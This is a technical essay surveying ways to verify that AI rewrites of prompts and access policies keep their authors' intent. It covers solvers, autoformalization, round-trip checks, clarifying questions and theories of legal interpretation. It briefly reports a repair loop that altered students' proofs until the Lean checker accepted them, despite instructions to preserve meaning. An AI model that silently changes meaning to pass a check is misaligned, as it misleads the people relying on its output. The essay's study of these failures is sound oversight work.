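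People are bad at making this comparison by eye. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, gave 41 software engineers and graduate students two differently worded policies that allowed exactly the same requests. Only 18 recognised that the second policy added no access, and only 16 that it removed none. With a tool that computes and describes the difference, the numbers rose to 39 and 38, although everyone had already seen the policies without the tool.

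### Counting the requests that changed

A solver can also count the requests in each difference. Suppose the payroll company has 40,000 possible requests, like the company in the earlier example. If six people are in the payroll group and two of them are contractors, the old policy allows four requests and the second rewrite allows six. The change affects only two of the 40,000 requests, but the owner may have wanted to block those two most.

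Cloud policies often match file names by pattern, and the number of possible names is infinite, so Vatsa and colleagues count only names up to a maximum length, which is 100 characters for AWS. In their example, a model grants access to everything beginning "project-" when the requirement was "project-data/". There are 95 printable characters, so dropping "data/" multiplies the number of matching names by $95^5$, or about 7.7 billion. The count is useful for ranking changes by breadth, but it doesn't measure how much data a change exposes today, because the company may have only three folders that begin with "project-".

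The same study compared 546 pairs of AWS policies, each an original and an altered copy. The altered policy was more permissive in 302 pairs, less permissive in 48, equivalent in 126 and incomparable in 44. The solver timed out on the other 26. These proportions depend on how the benchmark's creators altered the policies, so they don't indicate how often a repair model would loosen one. Hall and colleagues use this kind of solver in CloudFix only to check the listed requests, but a repair loop could also compare the whole repaired policy with the old one.

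### Permitting some changes and no others

A repair is supposed to change something, so equivalence is usually the wrong requirement. The owner can instead approve a set of requests $D$ on which the decision may change, and have the solver prove that nothing else does:

$$(O \wedge \neg D) \Rightarrow N \qquad\text{and}\qquad N \Rightarrow (O \vee D).$$

The first condition means the new policy still allows everything outside $D$ that the old one allowed. The second means it allows nothing new outside $D$. Suppose the owner agrees that Dana, one of the two payroll contractors, may read the salary table. The softened "deny" rule fails the second condition, and the solver returns the other contractor's request as the counterexample. If the owner would accept either decision on every request in $D$, a repair that meets both conditions adds nothing to $V$, the set of new violations. Leaving the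 policy unchanged also meets both conditions, so the owner must separately require that Dana gets access.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) derives such bounds from written requirements. A *floor* is a set of requests the policy must allow, and a *ceiling* is the largest set it may allow. In their example, a musician lets her band and her producer download tracks from an unreleased album, except tracks under embargo. When the researchers deleted the embargo rule from a finished policy, the solver found that the producer could download an embargoed track. The system reports such a failure to the model with an instruction to tighten the policy, and the model can't change the bounds.

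Given 200 requirements, each with a known correct policy, the system produced 197 policies, all provably within their bounds. Of these, 178 were equivalent to the correct policy. The same model got 132 right when it wrote policies directly. In each of the system's 19 incorrect policies, the bounds were wrong, so nearly 10% of the proofs certified a wrong policy. In 17 of the 19, the lower bound required access that the correct policy denied.

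Choosing the wrong vocabulary can make the bounds wrong. The musician's requirement is that "band members" may download tracks. If the system stores each user's role as text and checks for "band member", a member of any band can download her album. Vatsa and colleagues point out that no later check can detect this mistake, because every later check uses the same vocabulary.

### Turning a prompt into logic

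A prompt has no exact semantics, but a model can translate it into a formal language that does, a process called *autoformalization*. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translate an agent's prompt, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar rules, which software then enforces. Cedar's own tools check for contradictions and rules that have no effect, but only a model judge checks whether the rules mean what the documents meant.

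Their test used a medical-records benchmark and an 88-rule policy. On ordinary tasks, the translated rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Many of those blocks may be correct, because the policy requires confirmation before any change. But a single rule forbidding all changes would have blocked all 259, so the block rate is not evidence that the translation kept the policy's meaning.

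If translation were reliable, a developer could translate an old prompt and its rewrite into the same vocabulary and have a solver list the situations in which their requirements differ. Even if the requirements matched, a model might follow one wording more reliably than the other, so the developer would also have to run both prompts.

### A round trip through Texas law

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, propose a way to check a translation when nobody has a correct one to compare it with. The method, developed mainly at Stanford, works as follows:

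1. A model translates a rule into a logical formula, using a fixed vocabulary for the subject.
2. A separate call to the model, which sees the formula but not the rule, describes the formula in English.
3. A third call translates that description back into a formula.
4. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

If they differ, a model judge examines all four texts to find the first step that changed the meaning. It compares the rule with the first formula, then the first formula with its description. If both pairs match, it marks the last translation as faulty. A model repairs the faulty step using the judge's explanation, and the later steps run again, for up to three rounds.

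The researchers tried this on 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas statutes. The table gives the share of rules whose two formulas were equivalent. (One wildlife rule produced no formula with GPT-5.2.)

| Rules | Model | No repair | Redo all steps | Repair the diagnosed step | Same, with Claude diagnosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% | – |
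| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 84.7% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 81.8% | 85.7% | – |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 85.5% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

Repairing one step works well if the diagnosis is good. GPT-5.2 blamed the first translation in 83% of its diagnoses on traffic rules and 97% on wildlife rules, so it usually redid everything. The instruction to check the steps in order caused most of this. Without that instruction, GPT-5.2 blamed the first translation in 9% of the same traffic disagreements, down from 84%. A diagnosis that depends so heavily on the wording of the question is weak evidence of which step failed. One of the researchers diagnosed 11 failed round trips without seeing Claude's diagnoses, and agreed with Claude on seven.

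### Agreement between the formulas

The solver compares the two formulas only with each other, not with the original rule. If the second and third steps were perfect, every round trip would succeed, no matter how badly the first step misread the rule. Better models could therefore make the check less able to detect a bad first translation.

The shop's owner writes an instruction to refund "orders under 50 dollars", meaning the price before shipping. If the first translation compares 50 with the full amount charged, an accurate description of that formula would be "refund the order if the amount charged, including shipping, is under 50 dollars". Translating that description accurately would give the same formula again, and the solver would prove the two equivalent. Someone who read the description could still notice the mistake. But if the vocabulary has only a field called "order total",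 the description becomes "refund orders with a total under 50 dollars", and the mistake is very hard to notice in English too.

Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe agreement as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful translation. Their small human check suggests that it isn't necessary either. A researcher who did not know the solver's verdicts judged 13 of the 14 formulas that passed to be faithful, and 8 of the 11 that failed, so most of the failures were false alarms about the first formula. The other four formulas had only minor errors. With so few cases, the difference between the two groups could easily be chance.

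A larger automatic check does find a connection. A small language model compared each original rule with its English description and flagged pairs that seemed unrelated or contradictory. Across both models and both sets of rules, it flagged 15% of the rules that passed after repair and 31% of those that failed, probably because rules that are hard to translate tend to come out differently each time.

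The same data suggest that the repairs mostly improved agreement, not faithfulness. They raised the number of passing rules from 258 to 378 out of 453 (counting each model's attempt separately), but flagged rules fell only from 86 to 80. More than half of Claude's repairs changed only the last translation, which leaves the first formula and its description unchanged. The flags are noisy and would miss small corrections, so the repairs may have improved faithfulness more than these numbers show.

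Descriptions can also seem consistent when the formal meaning has changed. Vatsa and colleagues had models explain 587 AWS policies and then, in a fresh session, rebuild each policy from the explanation. Most reasoning models rebuilt an equivalent policy 86% to 94% of the time, but one Claude model did so only 36% of the time. Yet for every reasoning model, explanations of the original and rebuilt policies scored at least 91% for similarity, so that score would have missed most of the Claude model's errors.

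### Comparing the description with the requirement

A more direct check compares the description with the requirement the author wrote. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) have one model describe a formal text without seeing the requirement, and another decide whether the description and the requirement mean the same thing. One requirement was to remove the front element of a list, but the formal version removed the last. The first model described it as keeping "all elements except the last one", and the second model caught the mismatch. Hiding the requirement helps because a model that has just read "remove the front element" tends to read that into the formal text. When the researchers showed the requirement to the describing model, accuracy fell by 0.8 to 3.0 percentage points.

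They tested the method on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal texts in four formal languages. About a third of the pairs contained harmless rewordings, so that a judge couldn't score well just by noticing edits. The score was the average of two shares: good texts classified correctly and bad texts classified correctly. The method scored between 88% and 93%, while a single model call with the same hints scored between 83% and 89%.

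On Dafny programs, it caught 94.5% of the bad specifications and approved about 92% of the good ones. Dafny's verifier accepts all of the bad specifications with their programs. If one specification in ten were bad, a batch of 1,000 would produce about 170 warnings, 75 of them false, and five or six bad specifications would be missed.

Real misreadings may be harder to catch than these faults, because the researchers and earlier benchmark designers planted them. In the Isabelle language, 285 of the 310 bad statements were the original with a "not" in front. The benefit of the separate description also depends on the judge. It almost disappeared with the strongest judge in a variant where the judge could read the formal text too.

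### How often the first translation is wrong

Most measurements of translation errors come from mathematics. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a statement is well formed, but not that it means the same thing as the textbook's version. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had an agent built on GPT-5.2 translate 227 university-level statements into Lean. Lean accepted 198 of them (87.2%), but two model judges agreed that the meaning was right in only 131 (57.7%). Human reviewers examined the other 67 and found 54 wrong and 13 faithful, so at least 27% of the translations Lean accepted were wrong.

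The agent could revise a statement after Lean rejected it, which makes this another repair loop. Lean's feedback accounted for most of the increase in accepted statements, and nearly half of that increase failed the test of meaning.

Newer models do much better. With GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, one of the same judges accepted 83% of the statements, and a closer review attributed only 4 of the 54 rejections to translation errors. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two reviewers, so it may have repeated some misreadings from its own translations. But the judge gave different grades to the two translations in nine pairs that Lean proved equivalent, so some of its grades were definitely wrong.

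Zhang and colleagues also warn that agreement between two judges is not independent confirmation, because different language models tend to make the same mistakes. An expert found three errors among 70 translations that both judges had accepted.

The effect of shared mistakes is easy to calculate. Suppose two models each misread a fraction $e$ of the rules, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors. The chance that both misread the same rule is

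$$e^2 + \rho\,e(1-e).$$

If two models each misread 10% of rules when translating them into formulas, both are wrong on 1% of rules when their errors are independent, 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5, and 10% when they always misread the same rules. Comparing their formulas with a solver will catch some of these cases, because two wrong formulas can differ. It will miss cases where both models chose the same wrong reading, which is most likely when the rule's wording suggests that reading.

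Both models must also work from the original text. Using a different model for each step of a round trip doesn't help much if the first one misinterprets the rule, because the later ones don't receive the original.

Mechanical checks tend to make different mistakes from language models. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) includes a mechanical check that tests mathematical statements with actual numbers. It flagged 41 translations that were labelled correct in Zhang and colleagues' dataset, and reviewers found a defect in every one. Most of these defects were errors in the source, including a false bound that the translator had copied faithfully. The same paper's semantic check raised many more false alarms. On another dataset, it flagged 367 statements, 143 of them wrongly.

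### Corrections nobody asked for

Sometimes a translator changes the meaning of the original by correcting its mistakes. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a tool that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged that it had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, a student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean rejected the literal translation, so the repair loop corrected the student's mathematics until Lean accepted it. The model had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong.

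In other cases, the author would want the correction. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) discusses the textbook sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." Taken literally, this is false, because the empty set is compact and a function on it has no maximum. The paper counts a translation as faithful if it adds the condition that the set isn't empty, and as unfaithful if it doesn't. The textbook's author would welcome a condition that the text left out, but a teacher checking a student's proof needs to see the mistake. In a pilot on graduate-level analysis, the paper found changes of meaning in 19% of translations.

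## Asking the author, and judging when the author cannot be asked

Test cases, old prompts and formal requirements are all substitutes for the author's wishes, and none covers every situation. Infinitely many prompts agree on any finite set of examples and differ elsewhere, as Chan and Cotterell (2026) point out for programs in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*.

Authors don't always know what they want until they see examples. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that people needed criteria to grade a model's outputs, but had to grade some outputs before they could state their criteria. They also added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. The study calls this *criteria drift*. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found something similar, but questions how much of it is real drift rather than a reaction to the particular outputs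 people saw. If it is mostly a reaction, a different sample would have produced different criteria.

Several people may also share responsibility for a text and disagree about it. For example, the maintainers who reviewed patches their own projects had once merged turned down about a third of them. Even so, an author's answer about a specific case is better evidence of intent than anything a checker can compute. The practical problem is getting useful answers without asking hundreds of questions.

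### Asking about cases where the candidates differ

One way to ask efficiently is to find an input for which two candidate prompts give different results and ask the owner which result is right. Each answer rules out every candidate that gives the other result.

Suppose the refund shop's rewriter produces four candidate rules. Rule A compares the price of the goods with the 50-dollar limit, and rule B compares the total including shipping. Rule C counts express shipping but not standard shipping, and rule D refunds everything.

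| Order | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 dollars of goods, 8 for standard shipping | refund | escalate | refund | refund |
| 45 dollars of goods, 15 for express shipping | refund | escalate | escalate | refund |
| 60 dollars of goods, free shipping | escalate | escalate | escalate | refund |

The express order is the best one to ask about first because it splits the candidates evenly. If the owner answers "refund", that rules out B and C, and the 60-dollar order then separates A from D. If the owner answers "escalate", that rules out A and D, and the standard-shipping order separates B from C. Two answers are always enough this way, while starting with the 60-dollar order could take three, because "escalate" would rule out only D.

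If every question split the candidates evenly, ten answers would be enough for 1,000 candidates. Chan and Cotterell give a limit for less tidy cases. Let $p$ be the probability that a language model gives to the intended behaviour before any questions, and suppose that $p$ is at most one half and each answer carries at least $\gamma$ bits of information. (An even yes-or-no split carries one bit.) Their method stops when one behaviour has more than half the remaining probability, which takes at most

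$$\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\gamma}\log_2\frac{1}{2p} \right\rfloor + 1$$

questions. If $p$ is one in 1,000, that is nine questions when $\gamma$ is 1 and 18 when it is 0.5. A computer can run the candidates on hundreds of inputs and ask the owner about only a few, whereas the reviewer in the earlier calculation had to judge all 300.

Stopping at just over half is lenient, because the chosen program could be wrong nearly half the time even if the model's probabilities are accurate. Chan and Cotterell also found that inaccurate probabilities limited their results. The method still improved accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over a language-model agent working alone on a benchmark of hidden Python functions.

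A more basic limitation is that the questions only distinguish between the candidates on the list. Suppose the owner also wants staff to see a customer's fourth refund request in a month. None of the four rules mentions a customer's history, so no question would cover it, and the owner's answers would lead to A. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) recommends offering the likely interpretations as options and leaving room for an open answer. The open answer helps if the question reminds the owner of the missing rule.

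### TiCoder's experiments with people and simulated users

TiCoder, developed at Microsoft Research with university collaborators, applies this idea to code. A model writes many candidate programs and many tests from the same request. TiCoder runs every test on every program and picks the test that splits the programs most evenly. If $G^+$ is the set of programs that pass a test and $G^-$ the set that fail, the test's score is

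$$\frac{\min(|G^+|,|G^-|)}{\max(|G^+|,|G^-|)}.$$

The user then decides whether the test matches the request, and TiCoder removes the programs that contradict the answer. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) reports that, with a simulated user, TiCoder needed an average of 1.7 questions on one benchmark and 1.5 on another to reach a test the user would approve.

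In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tried it with 15 people, nine from academia and six from industry, though Lahiri describes all 15 as professional developers. Each did three short Python tasks with three different assistants. For each task, participants had to find the one correct program among five suggestions. One assistant only displayed the programs. The other two first asked them about two tests and removed the programs that contradicted their answers.

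| What the assistant asked | Tasks judged correctly | Reported mental workload, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 45 |
| "Should this test pass?" | 84% | 28 |
| "What should the output be?" | 64% | 30 |

The gain from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the gain to 64% was not. Both kinds of question reduced the reported workload without significantly increasing the time taken. The samples were small, and the published averages fit 6 correct answers out of 15, 11 out of 13 and 11 out of 17, which suggests that the three assistants were not used equally often, although that was the plan.

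Recognising a right answer was easier than producing one. In one test, the right answer was 0, the smallest number missing from the list [1, 2, 4, 6] when counting from 0. Everyone who was shown 0 agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply an answer gave 3. A mistake like this removes every correct program from the candidates, so users need a way to skip a question.

The participants also worked from a task description that the researchers gave them. The study therefore shows that people can apply a stated intent to a concrete case, but not that such questions bring out wishes they haven't stated.

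In a larger test, a simulated user answered from the reference solution and never made a mistake. Across seven models and two benchmarks, the published results show an average increase in the share of problems solved of 26 percentage points with five yes-or-no questions and 33.5 points with five questions about outputs. (The paper's abstract gives 46 points, which doesn't match its own results.) Output questions worked better with the simulated user, while yes-or-no questions worked better with real people, presumably because people make mistakes.

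A version for prompts would need repeated runs and questions about decisions, not wording, like the before-and-after comparison described earlier.

### Asking about policies, permissions and specifications

Some inputs are tedious to judge. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Alice, who wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. She edits one photo as an example, but she is also the only person smiling in it, so a program that blurs everyone who isn't smiling would fit too. Marking up a crowded photo would show which program she meant but take a long time. The paper's tool, Socrates, instead describes an imaginary photo of three people and offers a few options for who stays clear, such as only Alice, or Alice and one of the others. Each option covers a group of candidate programs, and each program belongs to exactly one option. Socrates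 found the intended program in every test, while earlier methods failed on up to 36% of tasks, and users answered its questions 38% more accurately.

*LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) proposes questioning network operators to decide where a new access rule belongs. A network device applies the first rule that matches, so a correct rule can do the wrong thing if it goes in the wrong place. Of 237 access lists at a large cloud provider, 69 had at least one pair of rules that gave opposite decisions on the same traffic, and 48 had more than 20 such pairs. The proposed method finds an input that two placements would treat differently and has the operator choose the right treatment. Each answer eliminates half the possible positions, so seven questions would be enough for a new rule that overlapped with 100 old ones. However, the prototype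 considers only the top and bottom of the list, and the researchers tested it on a small invented network without real operators.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) applies a similar approach to AI agents that ask permission for each action. If a user has always allowed an agent to read two files in a project, the system can offer one rule for the whole folder. The broader rule reduces interruptions but covers files the user may not have thought about. Naming the most sensitive of those files when offering the rule would make the user's choice more informative.

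Some questions change what the author wants. In *Sketch-based Access Control* (2026), participants read short stories about borderline cases under the access policies they had written, and several then added exceptions. One participant read about a guest who needs Wi-Fi a minute before the permitted hours and decided that the host could approve such requests. A repair based on the participant's earlier wording would have had no basis for adding this exception.

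A model can also fail to carry an answer into the rule it writes. In *Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked up to three or up to ten questions before a model wrote each of 189 formal specifications. A simulated developer with access to the correct specification answered the questions.

| Model that wrote the specification | Correct without questions | With up to 3 | With up to 10 |
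|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 112 | 124 | 124 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 113 | 122 | 122 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 120 | 121 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 114 | 109 | 106 |

None of these changes is statistically conclusive. Even the best case, which was GPT-5.6 with up to three questions, made 24 specifications correct but turned 12 correct ones wrong. The biggest losses were in postconditions. TiCoder avoids some of this risk by keeping each approved answer as a test, so a later rewrite that contradicts the answer will fail.

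### Models that write the test in the author's place

Often the author has left or has no time. *Reparo* (2026), a system for writing access policies, treats the intended behaviour as unavailable and has models infer test requests and expected decisions from an application's code and documents. Different models write the policy, and they don't receive the developers' existing policy, which may contain errors. This prevents simple copying, but the models can still share the misreadings described earlier.

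*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the team that measured drift) examined how well models do this job. In one exercise, a model received 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, had an F1 score of 0.77 when it judged the words one at a time but only 0.48 when it had to list all the acceptable ones. The gap was wider for code. Four Qwen models judged individual programs with F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90, but the test suites they wrote accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. Many of the tests specified wrong outputs or enforced requirements the task had never mentioned.

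In the earlier notation, such a checker's $C(x)$ leaves out much of $I(x)$. A repair loop that relies on it will reject good rewrites and keep those that happen to match the test writer's misunderstanding.

Reviewers rarely notice what is missing. Two mid-sized models caught 71% to 86% of the wrong entries the researchers added to an answer key, but restored only 10% to 15% of the right entries the researchers deleted. A reviewer can see a wrong entry on the page but has to think of a missing one, which the test writer has already failed to do.

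Models that tried to repair their own work did no better overall than they did in a single attempt. Each model produced ten answer sets for each problem, pooled them and judged each entry separately. The pools contained at most 55% of the acceptable answers, and the models were poor at removing their own mistakes.

Repair did work with an outside reference, a program known to be correct. Only 21% of the test suites written by the model Qwen2.5-14B accepted the reference program. The researchers ran that program on the inputs in each failing test and replaced any wrong expected output with the program's output. This raised the usable share to 69%. The repaired suites still caught 95% of wrong programs and rejected about 4% of correct ones, or 7.5% when the correct programs came from other model families.

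These results mostly concern older models with extended reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, GPT-5.1 listed acceptable words almost as well as it judged them. Claude Opus 4.8's test suites went from accepting 49% of correct programs to accepting 79%, but GPT-5.1's suites did not improve.

The repair worked because the models had chosen good inputs and only got the expected outputs wrong. This suggests having a model propose test cases for prompts and having the author decide what should happen in each. If the author is unavailable, past decisions on similar cases are a better reference than having the model check itself again.

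### Text, purpose or authorized revision

Past decisions don't cover every case either, and when they don't, someone has to interpret the rule. Suppose the shop's owner has left, and a customer splits a 400-dollar purchase into ten 40-dollar orders and asks for refunds on all of them. Under the old prompt, the AI grants them. A rewriter adds "Treat all orders that a customer places on one day as a single order." Whether this addition is a repair or a new violation depends on what gives a rule its meaning, which lawyers have long disagreed about.

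*Textualists* hold that a law means what its words would have conveyed to a reasonable reader when it was adopted. They argue that people can obey only the words they can read, that legislators with different aims agreed only on the text, and that a judge who looks beyond the text may end up enforcing a personal preference. Two prominent textualists, Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner, set out canons of interpretation from which He and colleagues adapted some of their reading strategies for AI rules. A textualist would take "ten orders" to mean ten orders and conclude that the rewrite changes the rule.

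*Purposivists* hold that legislators pass a law to achieve something and can't foresee every case, so a reader should prefer the meaning that serves the law's aim. In 1892, the US Supreme Court considered whether a New York church had broken a law against bringing in foreigners under contract for "labor or service of any kind" by hiring an English rector. The Court accepted that the words covered him but ruled for the church, because Congress had been trying to keep out cheap manual labour. A purposivist could see the shop's rewrite as a repair, since the limit was presumably meant to make staff check expensive refunds. But the owner might have set the limit only to spare staff from small claims, in which case the old prompt was working as intended.

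The difference could explain some of the disagreement among the seven annotators who compared revised constitutional rules. A duty to oppose torture and a ban on promoting it have similar purposes but clearly different texts.

A third position is that the authority to change an instruction comes from a process. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) discusses how a country such as Denmark could write a constitution for its own AI model. It starts from the debate between originalists, who hold that a constitution's meaning is fixed at its adoption and binds everyone afterwards, and living constitutionalists, who hold that it must respond to changing circumstances and values. The paper proposes a mixture in which basic commitments, such as human rights, stay relatively fixed, and citizens and a deliberative body can revise the rest through a public procedure that rules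 out silent edits. By this standard, the shop's rewrite is legitimate only if someone with authority over refunds adopts it, even if it serves the old rule's purpose well.

This seems the best standard for automated repair, because it doesn't let the rewriter decide what the author meant. The other views still help: until someone approves a change, the existing text is the safest guide for ordinary cases, and a rule's likely purpose helps identify which cases to send to a person. But the process view depends on a trustworthy process. Beltoft and colleagues tested theirs only in a simulation. The constitution stayed stable with half the citizens acting in bad faith, as long as three quarters of the deliberative body acted in good faith.

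### Leaving a record of reasons

An author can make later checks much easier by recording why a rule exists and how it applies to difficult cases. For the refund rule, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Reason | Staff should check any refund that could cost the shop 50 dollars or more |
| Decided cases | 45 dollars of goods plus 15 for express shipping: refund. Ten 40-dollar orders on one day: escalate |
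| Left open | Orders in foreign currencies |
| Rejected alternative | Refunding everything, because of fraud |
| Disagreement | The support manager wanted a limit of 100 dollars |
| Who may change it | The shop's owner |

With this record, a reviewer could reject "Resolve every refund request directly" without guessing what the owner wanted, and could accept the rule about same-day orders.

Parts of such a record already exist in working systems. In AutoCedar, Vatsa and colleagues tag each sentence of the requirements and record which access requests it constrains. The final policy may allow or deny any request that the requirements leave open. Recording the same distinction for prompts would let a reviewer tell a harmless change from a violation without asking the author. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an assistant for organising seminars that builds its record as it works. When a speaker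 asks to present by Zoom and no policy covers remote talks, the assistant asks the organiser and saves the answer for future use. It should also save the reason, or an exception for one speaker who couldn't travel may become a rule for everyone.

For a constitution with many authors, Beltoft and colleagues would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement survives informed discussion, belongs to a recognisable group and concerns values, not facts. The constitution then includes the minority's wording next to the majority's, with the reasons for each and a note of who proposed it. The same body drafts both, so that the minority's version isn't worse written. An underdetermined provision is one its authors deliberately left for later interpretation, for example where the laws of different countries conflict. A rewriter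 that clarified such a provision would be making a decision its authors had chosen to leave open.

A record of reasons can also be ambiguous or out of date. Dating each entry helps, because criteria drift makes an old answer weaker evidence than a recent one. The rewriter must not be able to edit the record, for the same reason that a patched PHP interpreter should not run its own tests. The author should also hold out some of the decided cases.
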